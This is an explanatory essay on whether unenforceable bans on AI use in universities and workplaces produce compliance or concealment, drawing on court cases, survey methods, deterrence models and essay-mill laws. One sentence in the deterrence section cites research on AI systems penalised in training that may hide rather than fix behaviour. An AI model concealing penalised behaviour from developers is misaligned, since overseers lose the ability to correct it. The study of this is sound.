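# Do bans on AI use that cannot be checked lead to concealment or to compliance?

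## What makes a ban unverifiable, and what counts as concealment?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many institutions have banned uses of AI that they have little means of checking. Universities forbid AI in coursework done at home. Some employers forbid staff to paste company documents into outside chatbots, some scientific journals forbid reviewers to upload manuscripts, and AI companies limit what their own staff and customers may do with a model. These bans are unverifiable, meaning that the rule-maker usually cannot establish that someone has broken them. Some people obey such a ban and others secretly break it, and the rule-maker struggles to tell the two groups apart.

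Suppose a lecturer sets a take-home essay and bans the use of AI tools. A student types the question into a chatbot, rewrites the answer in her own words and hands it in as her own work. The lecturer can question her or run the essay through an AI detector, which is software that estimates whether an AI wrote a text, but he couldn't be certain from either whether she had used AI. *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025), published by the Australian higher education regulator TEQSA, describes detecting such use with certainty as "all but impossible".

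The lecturer or his software can flag an innocent person or text (a false positive) or miss a real breach (a false negative). How far he can trust a flag also depends on the base rate, the share of the essays he checks that break the rule. If two essays in a hundred break it, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of innocent essays will produce about as many false accusations as true ones.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, describes one such mistake in *AI and academic misconduct*. A panel gave a student with autism a mark of zero for an essay that it judged to contain large sections of AI text. The student had supplied planning notes and pointed out that the same software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university then accepted as the student's own work. The OIA upheld the complaint, and when the university reconsidered the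 case, it found no misconduct.

### Detecting a breach, proving it and acting on it

People who call a ban unenforceable may mean that nobody can detect a breach, that nobody can prove one to a fair standard, or that nobody acts on one. In practice, these problems don't always occur together.

Detecting AI use, in the loose sense of having good reason to suspect it, is often easy. Computer science instructors interviewed for *To Police or to Guide* (2026) said that AI-generated code tends to use programming language features the course has not yet covered. Similarity scans, which compare submissions with one another, help less because a chatbot does not produce the same code each time.

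British universities usually require proof on the balance of probabilities, which the University of Bath's *What role may GenAI play in academic misconduct or poor academic practice* explains to staff as something being more likely to have happened than not. That is well short of the criminal standard, but the burden of proof lies on the university, and the OIA's *Casework note* advises panels to weigh detector output against notes, drafts, earlier work and the student's own account. The University of Adelaide's *Beyond the gut feeling* (2025) tells staff that neither a score from Turnitin, a widely used detector, nor a "feeling" about the style is enough to support a report.

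Two American cases on this point had opposite outcomes. In late 2024 a lecturer at Adelphi University in New York accused a first-year student, Orion Newby, over a history essay that Turnitin had scored as 100% AI-generated. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both rated it human. On 28 January 2026 a judge annulled the university's finding. Her reasons, according to FindLaw's text of *Newby v. Adelphi University*, were that the lecturer had written an email that weakened the accusation, and that the university had ignored the other detectors' results, denied Newby an adviser, and let the same official decide both the case and the appeal. She did not rule that Newby wrote the essay unaided. The penalty was a plagiarism workshop, and his family spent a six-figure sum on legal costs to reverse it, according to Newsday.

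In August 2024 Haishan Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, sat an exam that allowed notes and books but not AI. TechSpot reports that he took it remotely, over eight hours, while travelling to Morocco. His graders grew suspicious, and a hearing panel concluded that he had more likely than not used AI. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the panel relied on the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, on irrelevant sources and missing citations, and on inconsistencies in Yang's testimony, without using detector evidence. The university expelled him, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026. Yang denies using AI. A university can therefore sometimes establish that a breach nobody saw probably happened, but here that took a formal hearing and, counting the appeal, a year and a half.

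Some teachers act on suspected AI use without proof. *Academics 'marking students down' when they suspect AI use* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports on interviews with 33 academics in China's Greater Bay Area, some of whom marked students down on suspicion even where the assessment permitted AI. The opposite failure is to feel sure and let the matter drop. The instructors in *To Police or to Guide* complained of the hours detection takes, and many had given up looking for AI use after the fact and returned to supervised in-class exams on paper.

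### Degrees of verifiability

A ban on AI in those paper exams is close to verifiable, because an invigilator who can see every desk will usually notice a phone. A ban is harder to check in a remote exam like Yang's, where the examiner sees only the answers and their timing. It is harder still for a take-home essay, unless the student must also hand in drafts and answer questions in person. Private brainstorming is the hardest to check. A student might ask a chatbot for possible lines of argument, pick one and then write every sentence herself. If the rule forbids all AI use, she has broken it, but even a perfect detector of AI-written text would correctly find none in her essay.

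The University of Sydney's rules follow this scale. According to its *Academic integrity* page, students may not use AI in supervised assessments without express permission, but may use it in unsupervised ones if they acknowledge it. The rule for unsupervised work is a disclosure rule, meaning one that permits some or all AI use if the user declares it. Disclosure rules forbid fewer acts, but they still forbid failing to declare AI use, which is hard to check. In a case that the OIA summarised in *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a student left AI use off the declaration form for a dissertation, and the examiners learned of it because the student told them in an oral exam. Limits on how much AI a student may use are no easier to enforce. TEQSA warns universities that, in most instances, allowing any AI use in effect permits it for the whole task.

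The best-known statement of the problem is *Talk is cheap* (Corbin, Dawson and Liu, 2025), which distinguishes discursive changes to an assessment, which are instructions that students remain free to ignore, from structural changes, which alter the task itself so that students have to show the skill. Many universities publish "traffic light" schemes in which red means no AI. *Talk is cheap* argues that these schemes create an "enforcement illusion" because they look like road signals but lack the means of enforcement. Corbin, Dawson and Liu also fear that such schemes may put honest students at a disadvantage, as Times Higher Education's *Universities' AI safeguards promote 'enforcement illusion'* (2025) reports. Their critical analysis of policy frameworks establishes that students can ignore a red light at little risk. It does not measure how many do, and plenty of people keep rules that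 nobody checks.

### What people do when a ban arrives

Someone who already uses AI when a ban comes in can stop, carry on openly, carry on in secret, or take the activity elsewhere. Stopping is compliance, which means not doing the forbidden thing, whether out of fear of a penalty, agreement with the rule, loss of interest or any other motive. Concealment means doing the forbidden thing and lying or taking other steps to hide it. A student who rewords a chatbot's answer and submits it under a "no AI" rule is concealing her AI use even if nobody asks about it, because submitting the essay under that rule amounts to saying she wrote it without AI.

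People can keep their AI use private without concealing a violation. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026), a survey study, measures the wish to hide AI use with items such as "I intend to conceal my use of AI tools in coursework" and "I intend to keep my use of AI tools private". A student could agree with both out of embarrassment about a use that the course allows.

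Displacement means that the forbidden activity moves to another place, tool or supplier instead of stopping. It can overlap with concealment, as when an employee whose firm blocks a chatbot uses it on her own phone. It can also look like perfect compliance. A student who pays another person to write an essay instead of using AI, a form of what universities call contract cheating, obeys the ban but defeats its purpose.

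Because people respond to a ban in different ways, compliance and concealment can rise together. Suppose 100 people use AI openly for their essays. After a ban, 40 stop, 55 keep using AI but hide it, and 5 keep using it openly. Compliance has risen from 0 to 40 and concealment from 0 to 55, so an observer who counts only one will miss the rise in the other.

| What the observer counts | Before the ban | After the ban | Apparent fall |
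|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who uses AI | 100 | 60 | 40% |
| Open users only | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Open users, plus hidden users who admit it in a survey (if two in five do) | 100 | 27 | 73% |

A dean who counts open use will call the ban a near-total success. A critic can reply that 55 of the 60 remaining users now hide their use from the university. Both have correct numbers, but the dean overestimates how many people stopped, and the critic leaves out the 40 who did. Whether the ban was worthwhile depends on its purpose. If each use does harm, having 40 fewer users is a gain. If the university mainly needs to know which essays reflect a student's own ability, it may be worse off, because it used to know who the users were.

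### Why the answer is hard to measure

The "two in five" in the last row of the table comes from *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024), a survey of 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023. The university prohibits cheating with AI. A first offence means failing the subject, and a repeat can mean expulsion. The researchers used a list experiment, which doesn't require anyone to confess. They showed a control group four harmless statements, such as having once earned a top mark, and asked only how many were true. Another group saw the same four plus a fifth, about having cheated with ChatGPT. Students were assigned to the groups at random, so any difference in the average count should come from the fifth statement. The averages were 1.821 and 2.058, so an estimated 23.7% had cheated. When the researchers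 asked the control group directly, 9.6% said yes, about two-fifths of the estimated share.

The gap is evidence of social desirability bias, the tendency to give survey answers that make one look good. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) calls this bias a pervasive threat to survey data. The size of the gap is less certain, because with groups of about 460 students the margin of error on the 23.7% runs from roughly 10% to 37%. The method is unreliable in the smaller subgroups, where the study's figures imply that about minus 10% of newly enrolled women had cheated. The two methods gave similar results on future plans, 21.6% and 22.5%, so these students seem to have been franker about their plans than about their past behavior.

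Researchers can also avoid relying on confessions by asking people about others' AI use. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2024), Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas note that existing estimates of AI use differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. About 60% of the 338 University of Chicago students they surveyed said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. The researchers conclude that shame leads students to under-report. They also offer a rival explanation, set out in The Hechinger Report, that students overestimate their peers' use because AI is so visible on campus, much as students have long overestimated how much others drink. The survey cannot separate the two explanations, so the true figure could lie anywhere between 60% and 90%.

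Willingness to talk also depends on who is asking. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), more than a quarter of students admitted in an anonymous survey to cheating with AI, but only one of the 15 invited to an interview agreed. Answers about hypothetical rules are even weaker evidence. In a 2026 survey of more than 6,000 students at UK universities, 67% of those who used AI in their studies said they would not use it for an assessment if instructed not to, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026). This figure measures only what students said they would do, and those who use AI have the most reason to say they would comply.

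Even a perfect count of users would not show the effect of a ban, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose the number of users in a class falls from 100 to 60 after a ban, while in a similar class with no ban it falls from 100 to 85 as the novelty wears off. The ban accounts for 25 of the 40 who stopped. If the number in the other class had instead risen to 130, the ban would have prevented 70 people from using AI.

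Showing that a ban reduced use therefore requires figures from before and after the ban, a comparison group that faced no ban over the same period, and a measure that does not rely on people admitting to use. Few studies have all of these. *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025) surveyed students before and after a class on the limits of AI tools and found no reported rise in use for homework. The researchers declined to treat this as evidence about actual misconduct because they had no tool logs or comparison group. Even with logs, an employer would see the same fall in chatbot traffic whether staff stopped using chatbots or switched to their own phones.

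To show that a ban caused concealment, researchers must also know how much AI use people declare, and the gap between actual and declared use must be wider under the ban than it would be without one. People hide AI use for reasons unrelated to rules. Students in the Chicago research said that admitting to it was like admitting to being "lazy". The University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use* notes that teachers' policies vary, with some permitting AI if students cite it and others banning it. A 30-point gap in a survey that pools students under both kinds of rule therefore cannot show how much of the hiding the bans caused.

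## When does theory predict that people will hide a forbidden act?

Surveys seldom show how much hiding a ban has caused, but theory can suggest when a person would have reason to hide. Economists have worked on that question since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treated lawbreaking as a choice like any other. In Becker's account, a person commits an offence if she expects to gain more from it than from spending her time some other way.

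An offender can expect to gain less when conviction is more likely or the punishment is larger. A one-in-two chance of a £100 fine and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a £5,000 fine both cost £50 on average, so someone who cares only about the average will treat them alike. But policing costs money, while raising a fine costs very little. Becker therefore found that when offenders are indifferent to risk, society loses least by catching very few of them and punishing those few very heavily. A university that can rarely prove AI use, and threatens to expel anyone it does catch, has adopted much the same policy out of necessity.

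Setting the highest possible fine ignores what offenders do to avoid getting caught. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, models offenders who can spend resources to lower their chance of being fined, and finds that the highest possible fine is then not always the best one. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argues more generally that punishing an act discourages it but also encourages the people who still do it to put more effort into hiding it.

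Hiding a forbidden act can take a lot of work. Sanchirico describes companies that pay outside auditors to check that staff destroy documents on schedule, and a chip manufacturer, Rambus, that allegedly held an annual "shred day". Lying well also takes preparation, because the liar has to anticipate an investigator's questions and have answers ready. For a student, the work might mean rewording a chatbot's paragraphs, inventing earlier drafts and learning the essay well enough to discuss it.

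### A model with three choices

A small model can combine these ideas. Someone is deciding whether to use a chatbot where a rule forbids it. The use is worth *b* to her, in time saved or a better mark. The burden on her conscience from breaking the rule is *m*, and the burden of hiding the use is *c*. If the rule-maker flags her, she may face a penalty *F*. The chance of a flag is *dO* if she uses the chatbot openly, *dK* if she hides the use and *f* if she is innocent, so *f* is the false positive rate. For now, every flag leads to the penalty, and a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 is as bad to her as a certain loss of 10.

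| Choice | What she can expect |
|---|---|
| Comply | −*f*·*F* |
| Use it openly | *b* − *m* − *dO*·*F* |
| Use it and conceal it | *b* − *m* − *c* − *dK*·*F* |

Compare the last two rows first. She gets the benefit and breaks the rule either way, so *b* and *m* cancel out. Concealment beats openness when

(*dO* − *dK*)·*F* > *c*,

that is, when the expected penalty she escapes by hiding is larger than the cost of hiding. As long as hiding lowers her chance of a flag, raising *F* makes the left-hand side bigger. A larger penalty therefore always widens concealment's advantage over openness.

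Now compare the first row with the third. Compliance beats concealment when

(*dK* − *f*)·*F* > *b* − *m* − *c*.

The left-hand side is the extra penalty she can expect for a hidden breach compared with being innocent. The right-hand side is what a hidden breach is worth to her before any penalty. The penalty pushes her towards compliance only through the gap between *dK* and *f*. Sanchirico likewise suggests reading his results in terms of the difference between what the guilty and the innocent can expect to suffer. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, derives a matching condition for AI systems that developers penalise during training.

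If the checks flag hidden breaches no more often than they flag innocent people, the gap between the two rates is zero, and multiplying it by a larger penalty *F* still gives zero. Anyone who finds a hidden breach worthwhile will then commit one, whatever the penalty. Only a stronger conscience or making breaches harder to hide can stop them.

### Working through the numbers

Suppose *b* = 10, *m* = 3, *c* = 2, *dO* = 0.5, *dK* = 0.04, *f* = 0.01 and *F* = 100. The first row of the table below gives the results for these values, and each other row changes only one of them.

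| Case | Comply | Use openly | Conceal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | −1 | −43 | 1 | Conceal |
| Penalty *F* raised to 200 | −2 | −93 | −3 | Comply |
| False positive rate *f* raised to 0.04 | −4 | −43 | 1 | Conceal |
| Moral cost *m* raised to 10 | −1 | −50 | −6 | Comply |

With the starting numbers, she hides her AI use. Open use would be ruinous, and the 4% chance of a penalty for hidden use does not outweigh the benefit.

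Doubling the penalty makes her comply. It also raises the advantage of hiding her use over using the chatbot openly from 44 to 90, so anyone who still breaks the rule has even more reason to hide it. Obeying gets worse as well, because the expected penalty from a false accusation doubles. Solving the two conditions for the penalty *F* shows that she uses the chatbot openly when *F* is below about 4, hides her use when it is between about 4 and 167, and complies only above that. A rule-maker who starts with a token penalty and raises it step by step would see open use stop almost at once and might wrongly conclude that people were complying.

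Raising the false positive rate makes obeying a ban less attractive without changing the expected payoff from breaking it. If the increase leaves a person with a 4% risk of a penalty whether she hides her chatbot use or never opens one, her expected payoff from hiding is 5 higher than from obeying, even if the penalty is 10,000.

A moral cost of 10 cancels the whole benefit, so she complies. She would comply even if the false positive rate also rose to 0.04, because her payoff would be −4 from complying and −6 from concealing. Of the three changes, only this one works without detection.

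A penalty can also lead people to break the rule when checks flag innocent people more often than people who hide well. Suppose the moral cost is still 10, the false positive rate is 4%, and hidden use is flagged only 1% of the time. With no penalty, this scrupulous person obeys. With a penalty of 100, her payoff is −4 from obeying and −3 from hiding, so she hides her use.

### Who stops and who hides

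People differ in how much they would gain and how much their conscience would trouble them, so the same ban will lead some to stop and others to hide their use. Under the second condition, at the starting chances and a penalty of 100, a person complies if *b* − *m* is less than 5 and conceals if it is more. Take 100 people who all use chatbots openly when there is no penalty, and whose values of *b* − *m* are spread evenly between 0 and 10. A penalty of 100 makes 50 of them stop and 50 hide their use. At 200, 80 stop and 20 hide it. The higher penalty reduces use more, although everyone who still uses chatbots does so secretly.

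Counting flags would make the penalty look much more effective than it is. Before the penalty, the checks flagged 50 of the 100 open users. After a penalty of 100, they flag about 2 of the 50 hidden users and perhaps one innocent person, so flags drop by roughly 95% although only half the users have stopped. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, extended Malik's model and similarly found that tougher policies can lead to fewer arrests while offenders may commit more crimes.

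All this assumes there is only one way to hide. Sanchirico points out that enforcement presents offenders with a "menu" of detection probabilities, one for each level of effort to avoid detection. Suppose our chatbot user can spend 3 on hiding instead of 2, and so cut her chance of a flag from 4% to 1%. At a penalty of 20 she doesn't bother, because her payoff is 4.2 with the old method and 3.8 with the thorough one. At 100, the thorough method gives her 3 and the old one only 1. At 200, the thorough method gives her 2 and compliance gives her −2. The penalty that made her comply in the table no longer does, because she can now hide better.

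Sanchirico still expects higher penalties to deter on balance, because the effort of hiding also discourages people from breaking the rule. That holds here up to a point, but his analysis mostly leaves out wrongful punishment. Once our user can hide well enough to look innocent, each increase in the penalty hurts her just as much when she obeys as when she doesn't.

Hiding can also get easier with practice. When an employee sets up a private chatbot account on her own phone, most of *c* falls on the first use. If *c* is zero for her next use, then with the cheap method's 4% chance of a flag, the penalty must exceed 233 to make her stop, compared with 167 the first time. A ban may therefore do less if people already have workarounds when it starts.

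A uniform penalty pushes people towards the forbidden uses that are easiest to hide. Raskolnikov argues in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* that many taxpayers, when penalties are identical, choose the evasion methods that are hardest for the government to find. A student facing one penalty for every kind of AI use might stop copying paragraphs and start asking the chatbot for arguments to write up herself. If her lecturer considers this a lesser breach, the ban has done some good that no detector would show.

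Sanchirico thinks a second penalty for the cover-up is a weak remedy, because it gives people a reason to cover up the cover-up. He would rather make hiding less effective, for example by questioning people without letting them consult notes. In the model, this raises *dK* without changing *F*. More lenient treatment for people who own up would instead make openness more attractive.

### Certainty or severity?

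Doubling the chance of a flag is exactly as bad for someone who hides as doubling the penalty, but a higher penalty also hurts innocent people who are flagged. If *dK* rises from 0.04 to 0.08 and the penalty stays at 100, concealment yields −3 and compliance −1, whereas doubling the penalty gave −3 and −2. Better detection therefore favours compliance by a wider margin, provided that it doesn't also flag more innocent people. A lecturer who simply becomes more suspicious will probably flag more people who hide and more innocent people.

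Research on crime also favours detection. Daniel Nagin's review, *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment. He puts most weight on five studies of the threat of prison. In a randomised trial, the threat of a short jail term made people pay overdue court fines. In California, offenders who faced 25 years or more for a third serious crime had arrest rates about 20% lower than otherwise similar offenders who did not. The other three studies found no effect from longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, or from the tougher treatment that young people face once they count as adults. Nagin infers that lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence, although he stresses that the certainty of being caught deters only if something unpleasant follows.

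By contrast, studies of police presence consistently find that more officers mean less crime. Nagin attributes most of this to officers acting as "sentinels", whose presence deters people from offending, and finds little evidence that better investigation afterwards has the same effect. A misconduct panel that reads an essay weeks later is closer to a detective than to a sentinel such as an exam invigilator.

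The evidence that more certain punishment deters people may not apply to bans that nobody can check. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Street robbery rose sharply, but crimes such as fraud, which a patrolling officer would rarely notice anyway, changed much less. Secret AI use is more like fraud than robbery. Most of that evidence comes from offences that someone can see, and for other offences the rule-maker may be unable to make punishment more certain.

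Not all experiments agree. In laboratory tests reported in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen, 2012), increasing the severity of punishment deterred people more than an equivalent increase in its probability. The conflict may arise because laboratory volunteers do not enjoy risk. Becker showed that offenders must on balance enjoy it if they respond more to the odds of punishment than to its severity. Another possible reason is that experimenters can tell participants exactly what the penalty is, whereas criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes, according to the US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016).

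### What people believe, and what punishers do

In the model, people know the odds of being flagged, but their choice actually depends on what they believe the odds are. With the starting numbers, our user complies if she thinks hidden use has more than a 6% chance of being flagged, whatever the true figure is. A lecturer could therefore deter her with a detector that hardly works, until friends tell her they hid their AI use without being flagged.

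Beliefs about false accusations matter as much as beliefs about detection. If a student raises her estimate of the false accusation rate *f* by one percentage point, the chance of detection needed to make her comply also rises by one point. If she reads about Orion Newby's court case, she may decide that being honest would do little to protect her. Publicity about wrongful accusations can weaken a ban even among people who would never be wrongly accused.

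It is less clear that changing people's beliefs reliably changes what they do. In one of Nagin's five studies, young American men put their chance of going to jail for stealing a car 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached legal adulthood, but there was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

Few people do sums like these before opening a chatbot, and Becker did not claim that they do. He said his approach assumed neither perfect knowledge nor "lightning-fast calculation". The model is more useful for predicting how a group's behavior will shift when a rule changes than for predicting what one student will do. It also helps to read *F* broadly because, as Nagin points out, the disapproval of friends and family and the loss of standing can outweigh the official punishment. The Newby family's costly fight over a plagiarism workshop is consistent with this.

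A harder problem is that the size of the penalty may affect the chance of receiving it. In the model so far, every flag leads to punishment, but in practice a panel must decide whether the evidence is good enough. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) presents a model in which higher fines can make punishers less willing to punish when the law is uncertain, which weakens deterrence. This seems likely to happen with unprovable AI use, because a panel that would readily order a resubmission may hesitate to expel someone on a hunch. Suppose a penalty of 200 makes panels drop a quarter of all cases, guilty and innocent alike. The chance of punishment falls to 3% for hidden users and 0.75% for the innocent. Hiding is now worth −1 and complying −1.5, so she goes back to hiding.

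### Can a penalty weaken the moral motive?

The model also treats *m* as fixed, which assumes that the penalty doesn't affect a person's conscience. A well-known field experiment casts doubt on that. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of counting late pickups, the researchers had six randomly chosen centres fine parents 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for being ten minutes late or more. The other four centres charged nothing. Twelve weeks later the six centres dropped the fine.

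Late pick-ups rose at the centres that introduced the fine, from an average of 8 a week before it to about 16 while it was in force and nearly 19 in the four weeks after it ended. At the other centres the average fell gradually from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot decide between them from their data. The first is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract did not specify what would happen if they came late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. The fine showed them that the worst was 10 shekels, which in the model lowers the *F* they expected. The second is that parents had seen the teacher's patience as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. In the model, this lowers *m*, which stayed low after the fine was removed. Only the second explanation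 involves the moral motive, so the experiment is weaker evidence that penalties erode conscience than its fame suggests.

The day-care study also provides little evidence about concealment, because parents who arrive late cannot hide it and so were certain to be detected. The fine was small, at a time when babysitters earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. Later survey experiments did not reproduce the effect. Online respondents who imagined themselves in the day-care setting, or filling in a tax return, said they would break the rules less when there was a fine, and went back to their earlier answers when it ended. They showed very little sign that the fine had displaced their moral reasons. But they were answering questions about hypothetical rules.

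The evidence, then, does not establish that a penalty for secret AI use would weaken anyone's conscience, but even a small weakening could be enough to bring back concealment. At a penalty of 200, our chatbot user preferred compliance to concealment by a margin of only 1. If the same penalty led her to see the rule as a risk to manage and cut her moral cost from 3 to 1, concealment would leave her with −1 and compliance with −2, so she would go back to hiding her AI use.

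## What did laws against essay mills achieve?

Long before ChatGPT, universities faced cheating that they could rarely prove. Some students hand in essays that other people wrote, usually for money, and the essay mills that sell these essays have operated openly for decades. Several governments eventually made the trade a crime. Those laws are the closest thing to an earlier test of universities' current AI bans, although they punish the sellers and leave universities to deal with the students who buy.

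### Why bought essays are hard to catch

Text-matching software highlights passages that an essay shares with a store of existing texts, so it catches students who copy. An essay mill writes each order from scratch, which leaves nothing to match. According to *Essay mills and other contract cheating services* (Draper, Lancaster and colleagues, 2021), an administrator at a typical mill checks the order, writers bid for it, and the mill may run the finished essay through its own software to make sure that no plagiarism shows.

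Human markers do little better unless warned to look for bought work. When an Australian researcher bought history assignments from 13 mills and gave them to academics as ordinary student work, the academics passed 17 of the 25 they marked. They spotted some plagiarism in three, but failed none on suspicion that a student had bought it. A British minister told Parliament in December 2020 that nobody could say how widely students used essay mills, because universities struggle to recognise work written to order. Parallel Parliament's *Students* (2020) reproduces the answer.

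### How many students buy their work?

Since nobody can count bought essays directly, researchers mostly ask students whether they have bought one. *How Common Is Commercial Contract Cheating in Higher Education* (Newton, 2018) pooled 71 samples from 65 such studies, covering 54,514 students surveyed between 1978 and 2016. Overall, 3.52% said they had paid for an assignment. In the samples from 2014 onwards the figure was 15.7%, which would amount to 31 million students worldwide.

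The later figure is hard to interpret because students in these surveys also reported more of other kinds of cheating over time. They may have become more dishonest in general, or only more willing to admit it. Rates ranged from zero to more than 20% across samples, and the year of the survey accounted for only about 14% of that variation.

Most of the surveys were also weak. At least 50 of the 71 samples were made up of volunteers. In the 39 samples for which Newton could calculate a response rate, about 6% of the students approached had replied. In more than half of all samples, the researchers did not report telling students that their answers were anonymous. Newton expects the true rate to be higher than the surveys found. Students who have bought an essay have the most to fear from being asked about it. People who volunteer for surveys also tend to be older, female and well educated,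 while studies of cheating usually find more of it among men and younger students.

A team led by the psychologist Guy Curtis tried to overcome this problem by giving Australian students a reason to answer honestly. According to Times Higher Education's *Self-confessed cheats ‘the tip of the iceberg’*, the team used the "Bayesian truth serum", a scoring method invented by the economist Drazen Prelec. Students give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and answers that turn out to be more common than predicted score highly. People tend to treat their own experience as a guide to everyone else's, so a student who has bought an essay should expect others to underestimate how many have. She should therefore expect her honest answer to score best.

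A survey covered 4,098 students at six universities and six other higher education providers. When students knew that truthful answers would increase their reward, 2.46 times as many admitted to submitting ghost-written work as when they read ordinary survey instructions.

The researchers then corrected for buyers who still would not admit it by asking students how many of their peers cheated and how many of those would admit it. If 5% of students admit to buying an essay, but students think only half of all buyers would say so, the true share would be nearer 10%. The team estimated that 7.9% of Australian students had submitted work bought from a commercial service and that 11.4% had submitted ready-made work from commercial file-sharing sites. In an interview with *Universitas*, Guy Curtis put the total for contract cheating at 8 to 10%. Ordinary Australian surveys had put commercial contract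 cheating at about 2%.

The correction depends on students' guesses about one another, and students may overestimate their peers' cheating, as those in the Chicago survey may have overestimated their peers' AI use. Even so, when two ways of asking about the same behaviour in the same country give results that differ fourfold, the effect of any law is hard to judge. If a ban cut essay buying by a quarter, from 8% to 6%, the change would be much smaller than the difference between the methods' results.

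### Whom the laws punish

California passed the first law on contract cheating in 1976, and 17 American states now have such laws. *AI providers as criminal essay mills?* (Gaumann and Veale, 2024) compares these with the newer laws elsewhere. The table lists the four best-known national examples.

| Country | In force since | Heaviest penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 2011 | Fine of NZ$10,000 | The qualifications authority investigates but cannot prosecute |
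| Ireland | 2019 | Fine of €100,000, five years in prison, or both | The national quality body can prosecute |
| Australia | 2020 | Two years in prison, a fine, or both | The regulator, TEQSA, which can also have websites blocked |
| England | 28 June 2022 | Fine | The police and the Crown Prosecution Service |

All four laws forbid selling the work and advertising it, but none makes it a crime for a student to buy it. Under England's Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022, a student who uses an essay mill does not count as having encouraged or assisted the seller's offence.

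English lawmakers wrote the seller's offence broadly because mills have long protected themselves with small print that allows customers to use an essay only as a reference. The offence covers giving a student any material written for an assignment that she could use to complete it, if the result could not reasonably count as her own work. A seller has a defence if it could not reasonably have known that she might use the material this way, but a standard clause in which she promises not to is not enough on its own to prove this.

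The laws punish only sellers, so a student who buys an essay is no more likely to be caught by her university than before, and she faces the same penalty. The laws can still reduce cheating by making mills scarcer and more expensive, or by making students feel worse about using them. Tom Yates of the Quality Assurance Agency (QAA), which campaigned for the English law, told Times Higher Education in 2022 that the law's value lay in keeping adverts out of England and removing the excuse that buying essays is not illegal. He did not expect many convictions.

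### What enforcement followed

Before England banned essay mills, the government told Parliament that countries with similar laws appeared to have had limited success in prosecuting anyone (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Students*, 2019). New Zealand's law seems to have led to only one case, in 2014, against Ateama, a company accused of selling assignments to Chinese students. The authorities, who believed Ateama had earned NZ$1.1 million from cheating, settled out of court, according to Times Higher Education's *Study casts doubt on whether anti-cheating laws work* (2021), which also reported that Australia and Ireland had not yet prosecuted anyone.

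Australia went furthest, and Gaumann and Veale found no other country that had given its regulator a budget for the job. Enforcement has mostly meant blocking websites. In October 2021 a court ordered internet providers to block one mill, probably based in India. The regulator, TEQSA, then agreed with the main providers that it could have sites blocked without going to court. In 2022 it blocked 40 sites that together drew about half a million visits a month, and it was monitoring about 600 at the time. The visits roughly indicate how much traffic the blocks interrupted, but some visitors will have been browsing, and others could have moved to one of the several hundred sites that stayed open.

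In March 2026, Chegg, an American homework-help company, became the first to receive a financial penalty under the Australian law. Its subscribers submitted questions online, and experts hired through its Indian subsidiary posted answers. Chegg admitted that between November 2021 and May 2022 its experts had answered two assignments and an exam set by Monash University. The judge ordered it to pay A$500,000, less than a third of the maximum, plus costs. The penalty was still about a sixth of Chegg's annual revenue in Australia, going by the figures in Times Higher Education's *Chegg fined by Australian court for facilitating cheating* (2026).

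The Federal Court of Australia's *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency v Chegg, Inc* (2026) describes how the students were caught. One student's assignment contained the same errors as the Chegg expert's answer, and the student told Monash "I relied on Chegg to complete this assignment". Another admitted uploading screenshots of an exam on the day it was held. Chegg's experts provided the answers even though Chegg had told them not to answer exam questions and had made subscribers accept an honour code.

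The sales also left enough evidence for the court to date each question, answer and submission to within a few days. TEQSA's *Chegg penalised for contravening academic cheating laws* credits universities with gathering evidence and raising concerns early. The penalty still came almost four years after the last breach, even though Chegg was a listed company with a public website. A freelance writer who takes orders by private message would be much harder to pursue.

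### Did the laws reduce cheating?

Nobody appears to have measured essay buying before and after one of these laws and compared the change with that in a country without one. *The Causes and Prevention of Commercial Contract Cheating* (2022), a review of research published between 2012 and 2020, concluded that researchers were still far from establishing what causes the practice and had barely tested the remedies they recommended.

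The closest evidence concerns what students believe about the law. *Contract Cheating* (Awdry, Dawson and Sutherland-Smith, 2022) analysed answers from 7,126 students in several countries. According to Times Higher Education, 24% thought that outsourcing an assignment was against the law, 22% thought it was legal and 54% were unsure. Those who thought it was legal were only slightly more likely to admit having done it. This surprised Phillip Dawson, who had expected students who believed it was illegal to avoid it.

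This finding weakens Yates's hope that calling the trade illegal would change students' minds, but it does not show that the laws failed. The survey compared students with different beliefs at one time and relied on students' own admissions. A law can also work without any student knowing about it, if it drives sellers out of business or off the internet.

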